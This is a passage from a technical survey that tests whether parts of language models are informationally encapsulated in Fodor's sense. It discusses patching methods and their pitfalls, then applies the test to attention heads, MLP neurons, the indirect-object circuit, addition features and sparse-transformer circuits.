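*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests. Two experimenters who take their replacement activations from different texts may therefore get different scores for the same component, even if neither makes a mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the largest unexplained effect when rare failures matter, and such failures do matter for strict encapsulation.

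### Duplicate routes and compensation

A component can pass a patching test because the experimenter changed only one of several signals that carry $O$. Suppose it receives two copies of $O$ and outputs the larger one. If both are 1 and a patch sets only one of them to 0, the output is still 1, whichever copy is patched. The component therefore seems to ignore $O$, even though its output depends only on $O$.

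Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a similar example with a majority vote. Any set of routes that includes most of the voters fully explains the outcome, so a perfect score shows that those routes are *sufficient*, but not that the others are unused. In a transformer, information can also bypass any head or MLP block through the residual stream. It is therefore safest to start by changing $O$ in everything the component reads, and to patch single routes only to locate an effect found this way.

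Other parts may also compensate for a patch. The best-known evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task, including name movers, which copy the right name into the answer, and backups, which matter more when the name movers are missing. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effect of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another head went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

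They also found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 3.7, while ablating the circuit alone reduced it by about 4.8. The heads outside the circuit raise this preference when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is ablated. An ablation score for these heads would therefore depend on what else the experimenter had removed.

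Recording a component's own output avoids any compensation that happens after it. Parts between the patch and the component can still compensate, so the experimenter should run the test once with those parts free to respond and once with them held fixed. If a leak appears only when they are held fixed, the network normally cancels it before it reaches the component.

### Patching a subspace

So far we have assumed that the experimenter can tell which signals carry $O$. A single head's output often carries $D$ and $O$ together, spread across the same numbers. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a subspace of the activations that represents one variable. If $h_b$ is the activation in the run to be changed, $h_s$ is the activation in the other run, and the columns of $P$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the patched activation is

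$$h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

This replaces only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Training adjusts $P$, but not the network's weights, to make the patched network give the answer that a simple program would give if one of its variables had taken its value from the other run. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presented a version that also learns the subspace's size. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how similarly the program and the network respond to corresponding interventions (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

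A perfect score shows that the subspace controls the answer in the expected way, but not which components read the subspace or whether the components that compute the variable are unaffected by everything else. To test access, the experimenter can find a subspace for $O$, patch it into the input of only one component, and record that component's output.

The subspace may also encode more than the variable it is named after. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but that could be broken down into representations of the words themselves. A component that responded to a patch of that subspace might be responding to one of the words rather than to the relation between them.

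### Activations that no text produces

Patching combines parts of two runs and may produce activations that no real text would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometrical example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first number from the activation $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin. They also found that three common methods, including DAS, move activations away from their natural distribution in practice.

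An unnatural patch need not spoil a test. Grant and colleagues call a departure $v$ from natural activations harmless to a calculation if it lies in directions that do not affect the result, so that $W(h + v) = Wh$. A component's weights remove outside information under the same condition. A patch that is unnatural only in directions that do not affect the component therefore cannot make the component seem to leak. A patch can do so if it supplies input to weights that normally receive none.

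*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes such a case, in which a patch wakes a dormant pathway. A variant of its example with three neurons shows how this could mislead a test of encapsulation. Let the first neuron carry the outside information $o$, let the second always be 0, and let the third carry $d$. The component computes

$$c = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

It gives the first neuron no weight, so $c = d$ on every real text. Suppose the experimenter patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, along which the activations vary with $o$. If $o$ is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, the patch moves the neurons from $(1, 0, d)$ to $(3, 2, d)$, and the output rises from $d$ to $d + 4$. The component seems to use $o$ only because the patch activated the second neuron, which no text activates.

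The paper suggests splitting the direction into the part that can affect the output and the part that cannot, and patching only the part that can. Here that part is the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and the apparent leak disappears. A second check is to compare how much each part varies across real inputs.

Another check is to patch the whole activation, which in the example changes the neurons to $(5, 0, d)$ and leaves the output at $d$. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this as a reference for every learned subspace, because copying the whole state involves no training. They proved that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has an opposite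 effect. In the example, patching the chosen direction adds 4 to the output and patching the remainder subtracts 4.

Such excesses are common in published results. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS's median score is two to three times that of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess in their own experiments to the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained toward the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. The usual objective also produced effects at places in the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect. They report that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation of one earlier case, but the comparison with the whole state does not depend on that explanation.

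The crossed inputs from the previous test offer a further safeguard because they include real phrases with the combination the patch is supposed to create, such as a plural subject with an implausible description. The patched activation should be close to the activations for those phrases, and the component should respond similarly to both. Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem during training by adding a term that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a model with seven billion parameters, this lowered the divergence without reducing accuracy.

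### Fast approximations

A separate run for each patch becomes expensive when there are thousands of neurons to test. Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used to rank neurons, estimates all the effects at once. If $a$ is an activation, $\delta$ is the change that a patch would make to it, and $M$ is the quantity being measured, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

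where $\nabla_a M$ is the slope of $M$ at $a$. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass. Researchers usually take $M$ from the final answer. To study access, the experimenter can take the component's output as $M$ and get an estimate of how much every earlier activation affects it.

The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimate with exact patching in models of up to nine billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which put its effect too low by a factor of 4.4.

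They found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. It might therefore be smaller when the measurement stops at a component a few layers later, though their experiments measured effects on the model's predictions. Their remedy is to add a second term that accounts for how the slope changes:

$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. Half the absolute size of $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, divided by that of $\hat\Delta$, also serves as a warning score. In one model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. The correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in one case. In another, where the patches were unusually large, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and applying it in five smaller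 steps brought the error down to 18%.

For encapsulation, the most serious error is estimating a real effect as zero. Suppose a component outputs 0 until a signal carrying $O$ exceeds 1, and then outputs the amount above 1. If a patch raises the signal from 0 to 3, the output rises by 2. But the slope and second derivative at 0 are both zero, so the estimate and its correction are zero too. Attribution patching can help find leaks, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that there are none. Exact patching is often practical when only one component is under test. Even a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads before it, so testing each head separately takes 144 patched runs for each pair of texts.

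## Attention heads, neurons and small circuits against the test

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tests part of a trained network for informational encapsulation under that name. Saha and colleagues cite Fodor but look for subspaces that serve different functions. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turned Fodor's criteria for having concepts into tests that a model can pass or fail, but did not cover his criteria for modules.

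The evidence therefore has to come from experiments with other aims. Several of these changed something outside a component's job, so we can work out what the dedicated inputs $D$ and the outside information $O$ would be, and how the component performed.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Information can affect an attention head's output through its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and through its values, which determine what it copies from there. Suppose a head always attends only to the previous token, however the text is worded. If it copies everything in the residual stream at that position, its output will still change with every fact that earlier layers have written there. Another head might search the whole text for the word most relevant to the topic and copy only whether that word is plural. Almost anything in the text could affect where this head attends.

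*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) separates the two kinds of access in real models. It calculates what a head adds to the residual stream on average, given the tokens involved, and measures how far the head's output departs from this average in a particular text. The departure is the sum of two terms, one for unusual attention and one for unusual content in what the head copies.

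This departure does not measure an outside share, because some heads' function is to respond to the particular text. Heads that earlier studies had linked to learning from examples in the prompt cluster at the top of the ranking, and they would rank there even if they used only their dedicated inputs.

### Heads that attend by position

The simplest candidate for encapsulation is a head that attends according to the distance between two positions ($D$), regardless of the words in the text ($O$). *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) writes a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ as the sum of a content term and a position term. A head attends by position alone if the content term is the same for all words. The theory assumes this property, which it calls content-neutrality, so it doesn't show that trained heads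 have it.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* made a similar split in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Because softmax turns sums into products, the attention to position $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{p_j\,c_j}{\sum_u p_u\,c_u},$$

where $p_j$ depends on position and $c_j$ on the word there. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 for the previous token and 0.1 for all the others together. If every word has $c = 1$, the previous token gets 90% of the attention. If the other words have $c = 3$, it gets only $0.9/(0.9+0.3)$, or 75%.

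In the six heads the study examined, this approximation typically misplaced about 5% of the attention. This is evidence that position and content can be separated, but it doesn't show that content is absent. The positional factor had one of three shapes in this layer. It favoured nearby tokens in some heads, was spread evenly in others, and decayed slowly with distance in the rest. The shape depended only weakly on the current token. But three of the six heads also gave extra weight to common function words, and computer code produced unusual totals in two of them.

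Other heads prefer rare tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) used the weights to calculate how strongly first-layer heads favour each token regardless of the current one. This preference's correlation with the token's frequency in ordinary text was −0.68 for one head and −0.31 for another.

So these heads partly pass the test for where they attend, because position sets the broad pattern and the words adjust it. They fail it for what they copy, because a head that averages over a long stretch of text brings in information from all of it.

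Designers can fix a head's attention pattern completely. Adler and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment in which Raganato and colleagues replaced all but one attention head in each encoder layer of a translation system with fixed positional patterns. Translation quality did not suffer, which suggests that attention is often more flexible than a head's task requires.

A previous-token head is a positional head that attends one position back. *Interpretability in the Wild* found two in GPT-2 Small, heads 2.2 and 4.11 (the first number is the layer, counting from 0), and tested them on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Both attended mainly to the previous token. Random tokens vary the words about as much as possible, so this is good evidence that the heads' attention to the previous position does not depend on any particular text.

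It is less clear how constant that preference is. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) identified previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 of another model by the fraction of their attention that goes to the previous position, averaged over 50 short passages. A head that always gives that position 80% of its attention can have the same average as one that varies between 60% and 100%, but only the first head's fraction is independent of the words.

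Head 4.11's copying, however, may not be encapsulated. Four earlier layers have already added to the stream it reads, so the previous position may also carry information about the topic or tone of the text. If the head's job is to pass on the identity of the previous word, that is outside information. An experimenter could test whether any of it affects the head's output by keeping the previous word the same, changing the text before it, and recording the output. The search found no such experiment.

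Induction heads also account for only a small part of what attention does. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Excluding attention to uninformative positions, 8.1% went to the previous token and 18.4% to content words at least 65 tokens back. Only 1.7% went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, which is where an induction head attends.

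### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The simplest choice of $D$ is the current token, its earlier occurrence and the token that followed that occurrence, with the rest of the text as $O$. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a network that needs little more than $D$. The network has two layers with one head each and no MLP blocks, and it learned to complete artificial lists of items and labels. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Even in the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested by path patching, the keys depended on more than two tokens.

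*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests one source of the extra dependence. It compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small by looking at the ten features most closely tied to each. Head 5.1 seems to specialise in long matches, in which at least two tokens in a row have occurred before, whereas head 5.5 mostly handles short ones. Head 5.1 therefore fails the test with the simple $D$. An experimenter who declared the last few tokens as its dedicated inputs before running the test could still find that it ignores everything else.

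The usual way of finding induction heads cannot show whether they also use meaning. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each token attended to the token that had followed its earlier occurrence. A high score shows that a head can work without meaningful text, but the head might still respond to meaning in ordinary text.

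Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) returned to the role of meaning in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, they distinguished two kinds of attention head. Token copiers raise the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence. Concept copiers raise the probability of a token further ahead in a name or long word, which suggests that they carry the whole unit. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy this word, most token copiers attend to "window", while concept copiers attend to "ane", where information about the whole word is available.

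Token-copying and concept-copying heads overlap little. Removing the 32 strongest token copiers made Llama-2-7b paraphrase sentences that it had been copying exactly. Removing the concept copiers made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. This double dissociation shows which tasks depend on each kind of head, but not what information the heads can access.

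The attention patterns are better evidence about access. Head 11.2 of Llama-2-7b ranks third among the token copiers, yet it also attends to "ane". If its job is to copy the next token, then whether the following tokens form a word is outside information, and the head fails the test because that information affects where it attends. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. Someone could take this as the head's job and count word boundaries among its dedicated inputs, but they would then have to test the head against that description on new text.

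The question is still open for the other token copiers. A direct test could keep "the window" in the earlier text and vary only the tokens that follow it, which would complete a word in half of the inputs and be random in the other half. A head encapsulated from word meaning should attend to "window" equally in both halves, apart from the small leak through softmax.

Concept copiers could be encapsulated from the language of the text. Feucht and colleagues report that the word representations these heads output do not depend on the language. Here $D$ would be the concept and $O$ the language. To measure the outside share, we would need to compare how much a head's output changes between "waxwing" and its Russian translation with how much it changes between the names of two different birds.

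*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that induction heads only match tokens. It compared them with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. The two sets are mostly distinct, but in most models the top heads of each kind rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other kind's score. So heads that are good at matching tokens also tend to carry some information about the task.

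Adler and colleagues found that access of this sort develops during training. In three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, they replaced every attention head with its average behaviour for the tokens involved. Early in training, this made no difference to the model's prediction error on real text. A difference appeared around the time induction did, and then grew. The unchanged error doesn't prove that heads early in training gave the same output in every context. But the result fits what Jarvis and colleagues found in linear networks, where training gives weight to any information that helps.

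### The first MLP blocks

The first MLP block of a transformer runs after only one layer of attention, so we might expect it to process mainly the current token. *Interpretability in the Wild* treated it roughly this way, taking the representation of each name from the residual stream just after this block. On this view, $D$ is the current token and its position, and $O$ is the surrounding text.

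*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* comes close to testing the claim. It fixed the current token as "the", halfway through the longest text GPT-2 Small can take, and used the weights to calculate how much every other word in the text would push each neuron up or down. One neuron distinguishes British from American English. Words such as "favour", "colour" and "BBC" push it one way, and "favor", "color" and "Texas" the other. The current token is the same in both cases, so the neuron is not encapsulated from the surrounding text.

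The study set its threshold to pick out at least 100 neurons, so we cannot use that number to estimate how common such neurons are. It also kept the current token fixed, so we cannot compute an outside share from its results. The block as a whole fails the test, though most of it may depend overwhelmingly on the current token.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), a study of GPT-2 Medium, suggests that later blocks depend on context even more. It tried to predict when a simpler, linear calculation could replace an MLP block's output. In the last layer, information about the context predicted this almost as well as the full activation did (scores of 0.605 and 0.609, where 0.5 is chance), while the token alone scored 0.567. All three predictions are weak, and they concern how the block computes rather than what it outputs. Still, they don't support the idea that an MLP block mostly looks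 up the current word.

### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" offers some of the best data, because *Interpretability in the Wild* varied two kinds of information separately. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads then carry this result to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

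The result could specify *which* name occurs twice or *where* it first occurred. To separate these, the researchers patched the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences and measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

| Name signal in the patch | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
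| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the logit difference. If the job of these heads is to indicate the position, then the name is outside information. Assuming the top and bottom rows are equally common, we calculate that about 15% of the variance in the logit difference remains when the position signal is fixed. The S-inhibition heads are therefore not encapsulated from the name. They do well on another piece of outside information, the length of the text before the sentence. Lengthening that text while keeping the distance between the two occurrences of "John" the same changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57.

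The heads that detect the repetition do better on the test for the name. When the researchers patched in these heads' output from sentences with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop for the S-inhibition heads. New names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads must still have access to names to determine where they attend, because they can only detect a repetition by comparing names, but their output seems to leave the name out. Previous-token heads are the opposite, since they attend without regard to the words and may copy anything.

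This is only a partial pass because every figure comes from the model's final scores, not from the output of the early heads.

The name movers' attention and copying also depend on different information. Where they attend depends on the S-inhibition heads, and so on the rest of the sentence, but they mostly copy whichever name they attend to. The researchers calculated what each of the three main name movers would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for the average head. This high copy score does not establish encapsulation, because a head can promote the right name and still pass on other facts about the person.

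The circuit as a whole seems to fail the test. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the one that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. This doesn't change who receives the gift, but it reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. Mentioning John there instead of Mary slightly raised the logit difference, to 3.64, so the drop was not due just to adding a sentence. The circuit detects repeated names, and the sentence about Mary causes both names to be repeated. Parts of the model outside the circuit's 26 heads may also have contributed to the errors.

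### Addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. Anthropic's researchers traced these routes in 2025 using a second, more readable network that they had trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. One of the second network's units, which the researchers call features, responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it supports an answer that ends in 5.

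Within plain sums, the evidence for encapsulation is fairly good. $D$ is the last digit of each number and $O$ is its tens digit. The researchers recorded the activity of such features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which covers every combination of $D$ and $O$. They show the results as patterns in a plot, without a measure of variance, so they could have missed a small influence of the tens digits.

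The same feature is active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict the minute at which a measurement ends. In a list of references, it helps predict the year of a journal volume. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model uses the feature there.

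We would expect an encapsulated component to be reused across such different contexts, but reuse alone is not sufficient evidence of encapsulation, because a feature can be active in every context and still vary in strength with the context. Suppose that when the digits are right, a feature's activation is 10 in a plain sum, 6 in the table and 4 in the reference, and that it is 0 whenever the digits are wrong. The feature distinguishes right digits from wrong ones in all three contexts. But if the contexts are equally common, and the digits are right half the time in each, the outside share is about 22%.

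The way researchers look for reuse also makes them more likely to find it. They look at texts in which the feature is active, so they miss texts in which the right digits occur but the feature is inactive. Reuse can instead be a sign that a component does several unrelated things. The 2024 study of GPT-2 Small interpreted head 10.2 this way after finding that it matters both for copying digits and for completing web addresses.

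In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) asked a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to add a number and then double the result. Whether they could detect the intermediate result inside the model depended on whether the added number was 10 or 100. Similar arithmetic problems in different contexts may therefore not use the same step, which is why the replacement experiment on the journal reference matters.

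Context can influence the model's computation before and after the Haiku feature without counting against the feature's encapsulation. In the reference, the model must first determine that an addition would help and retrieve a date that the text does not mention. The date is then a dedicated input to the feature, even though another part of the model supplied it. Context can also act afterwards. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 by default push the model to answer 9, but other features indicate that there is a further step, and the model uses the 9 to reach 27. A change in the Haiku feature's activation would count against its encapsulation if the two numbers reached it in the same form and only the context differed. This has not been tested, but an experimenter could check it by patching the signals for the numbers from a plain sum into the table and the reference.

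### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In most networks, each component has so many incoming connections that it is hard to tell from the weights what information it cannot use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A missing connection blocks a signal on every input, so an experimenter can read some restrictions directly from the wiring. For the same prediction error, the circuits behind simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models.

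One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. $D$ is the type of the opening mark, and $O$ is the rest of the program. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. When the researchers froze everything outside this circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task.

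That result shows that the circuit needs no outside information, but it doesn't rule out outside information reaching the circuit. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 may carry information in or out. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the circuit's parts keep the same meaning across all the training data, while others do not.

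The circuit's wiring suggests a way to test its encapsulation. The head attends to an opening quotation mark, but the description of the circuit includes no mechanism for selecting the one that belongs to the current string. An earlier string in the other kind of quotation marks could therefore split the head's attention. If this weakened the copied signal, the circuit would fail the encapsulation test for that $O$. The circuit has not been tested this way, although few learned circuits would be easier to test.

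Gao and colleagues in effect ran the test on a second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. Here $D$ is the list's nesting depth, and $O$ includes its length and the text before it. One head detects open brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later head uses a high average as an indicator of nesting.

Suppose the model closes two brackets when more than 15% of the tokens are open brackets, and one otherwise. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens gives 10%, and a nested list with two gives 20%, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens but still has two open brackets, the share falls to 10% and the model closes only one. If a comment adds two unmatched open brackets in front of the flat list, the share rises to $3/12$, or 25%, and the model closes two brackets instead of one.

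Both errors occurred in the real model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made it close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it use only one. In the second case the researchers also recorded the depth signal, which weakened as the list grew, as the average would. The circuit therefore failed the test when they varied outside information, kept the dedicated input the same and measured the component's own output. In the invented example, with lists of 10 and 20 tokens equally common, length accounts for about 53% of the signal's variance.

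The failure on long lists also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, so it is not peculiar to sparse networks. The circuit can still do its job well on typical code, where lists are short enough for the average to work. Python's rules for closing a list depend on the number of brackets still open, however long the list is, which gives us a reason to declare depth as $D$ before looking at how the circuit works. If we instead treated the proportion of open brackets as the circuit's real input, it would pass.

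## Grammar and logical reasoning in language models against the test

Fodor expected parsing to be encapsulated, because a parser needs only the words it receives and its stored grammar, but not reasoning, because deciding what to believe may require anything a person knows. In a language model organised this way, the parts that make verbs agree with their subjects would work the same whether or not a sentence made sense, while the parts that reason would draw on anything the model had learned. Training need not produce this arrangement, so we need separate evidence about grammar and reasoning.

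### Agreement in sentences that make no sense

In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues tested whether networks need meaning to get agreement right. They took real sentences in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian and replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. The new sentences were like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. The LSTMs, trained only to predict the next word, usually chose the right verb form even in the nonsense sentences, though less often than in the originals. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the nonsense sentences.

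A network can therefore work out agreement with little help from meaning. But this doesn't show that any part of it is unable to use meaning, because a nonsense sentence has hardly any useful meaning.

The errors are just as hard to interpret. If a model continues "The newspapers near the dog" with "barks" instead of "bark", its number neuron may have favoured the plural as strongly as usual, but another component that associates dogs with barking may have outweighed it.

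Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau found in 2022 that BERT, an early transformer, handled subject-verb agreement well in simple nonsense sentences but failed when there was even one distracting noun, such as "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". BERT apparently relied on familiar combinations of words when the structure was harder. A component that passes the test on short, easy phrases may therefore still use meaning elsewhere, so the class of inputs should include sentences with distracting nouns.

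Lakretz and colleagues (2019) examined one of Gulordava's LSTMs and found two units, one for singular and one for plural subjects, that retain the subject's number while other words intervene. In seven larger models, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025) located the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped, including those for agreement between "these" and "keys" and between a subject and its verb. Han and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that some neurons specialise in number agreement. Neither study was designed to measure how much these units change when a sentence becomes implausible but its grammar stays the same. The crossed design with nests and trees would be a natural way to test this.

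Han and colleagues found neurons for each of their four domains, but only the language neurons had a substantial presence in early layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers parse the input and that reasoning then works on the result, which is the order Fodor would expect. In a transformer, this order keeps some information from the early layers by design, because a neuron there cannot use what later layers compute, even about a word processed long before. Such a conclusion can reach the early layers only if the model outputs it as text and then processes that text as input.

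Like the causal mask, this restriction holds regardless of what the network has learned. It doesn't show whether grammar is encapsulated from facts that earlier layers have retrieved, or whether language neurons in the middle and late layers are encapsulated from anything.

### Fodor's argument about general reasoning

Fodor called the systems that decide what to believe and what to do *central* systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument that they are not modular roughly as follows:

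1. Central systems are responsible for forming beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is isotropic and Quinean.
3. An informationally encapsulated system cannot carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. Modular systems are informationally encapsulated.
5. So central systems are not modular.

A process is isotropic if anything the person knows could turn out to be relevant to the conclusion. Fodor's example was that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy". A process is Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine) if how well a hypothesis is supported depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as conservatism. Suppose your kitchen thermometer reads 60°C on a cool day. Concluding that it is broken is more conservative than believing it, because you can keep nearly all your other beliefs. You can't establish this by examining only the thermometer and a few related facts.

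If we treat the reading as the dedicated input and the reasoner's other beliefs as outside information, a good reasoner should fail the test for encapsulation. Learning that the oven door has been open for an hour should change what the reasoner concludes from the same reading.

The second premise is open to question because Fodor supported it by analogy with science. Scientists test theories over decades, in large groups and with access to libraries, whereas someone deciding whether the bus is late may consult only a timetable and a watch. The phrase "in principle" also raises a difficulty. An ideal reasoner would take into account that botany could be relevant to astronomy, but an actual mind might have no way of bringing the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the argument needs only the claim that central processes are *relatively* global, which is hard to deny. It describes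 the third premise as close to a conceptual truth. Most objections have therefore been to the fourth premise. If Carruthers is right that a module needs only wide-scope encapsulation, central systems could be modular in his sense but would still fail Fodor's requirement.

Fodor also concluded that central systems are unlikely to have a neat division of labour in the brain. He reasoned that if every process has access to all the data, any piece of neural tissue should be much like any other. Han and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning, which counts against this expectation, at least as a rule for all intelligent systems. The finding isn't evidence against Fodor's second premise, because specialised neurons may still have access to all the data.

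### A reasoner that receives its knowledge from outside

A recent reply to Fodor concerns reasoning about what other people believe and want, which psychologists call theory of mind. This seems to be a clear case of reasoning that can draw on any kind of knowledge. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) discuss a computer model of how people interpret a cartoon of a hungry student looking for a food truck. To infer her tastes from her path, the model needs facts about distances and walls as well as psychology. Its code mixes the two, so there is no boundary around the psychology. But a model that contained only psychology could not infer anything about the student. A follower of Fodor would conclude that a system for theory of mind must be either useless or unencapsulated.

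Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is more like a programming language. Their example is memo, a language with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". Its compiler, the program that turns memo code into a calculation, contains the rules by which agents choose actions and revise beliefs, but nothing about walls or food trucks, which each user has to describe in the code. Similarly, the database language SQL can find two-bedroom flats near a station even though its compiler has no built-in information about bedrooms.

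They then connected memo to a large language model, DeepSeek v4, which decided what knowledge each problem needed and wrote the code. In one problem, Travis lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel, who studies somewhere in the University of California. Does he think she is at Irvine? The language model wrote a table $U$ that gave a value to driving, taking the train and flying to each of nine campuses. Flying scored −2 for Irvine and 5 for Berkeley. On the memo program's assumptions, the probability that Travis would fly to campus $s$ is

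$$P(\text{fly} \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,\,\text{fly})}}{\sum_a e^{\beta U(s,\,a)}},$$

where the sum covers the three ways of travelling and $\beta$ is how reliably he picks the best one. If $\beta$ is 1, he would fly to Irvine with a probability of about 0.2% and to Berkeley with a probability of about 98%. The program starts with all campuses equally likely and applies Bayes' rule. After the ticket, the probability of Irvine falls to about 0.06% and that of Berkeley rises to about 27%.

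If we replaced the campus names with meaningless labels, the table would give the same probabilities. With the table as its dedicated input, the compiler has an outside share of 0 for all other facts about California. Chandra and colleagues call such systems wide-scope encapsulated, because a user can give them any small selection of outside knowledge. If that knowledge is part of the code the compiler analyses, however, it seems to count as input, and the compiler may also satisfy Fodor's stricter requirement. The classification is less clear when a program calls another system while it runs. In a second example, a memo program queries a physics simulator to check whether a jump would clear a wall.

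The language model, not the compiler, selects the facts that matter to this problem, such as the cost of a flight but not the chemistry of bricks. Fodor thought no encapsulated system could make this selection. The example therefore doesn't refute his argument about belief formation as a whole, but it shows that an encapsulated part can do much of the calculation once something else has selected the relevant facts. People designed memo to work this way, so it isn't evidence that training would produce such a part in a network.

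### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

Deductive logic is a better place to look for an encapsulated reasoner in a trained network. Fodor's argument concerns inferences in which the evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The validity of a deductive argument depends only on its form, so nothing else a person knows is relevant. An experimenter can therefore declare the argument's form as $D$ and the believability of its conclusion as $O$, and justify that choice independently of the result.

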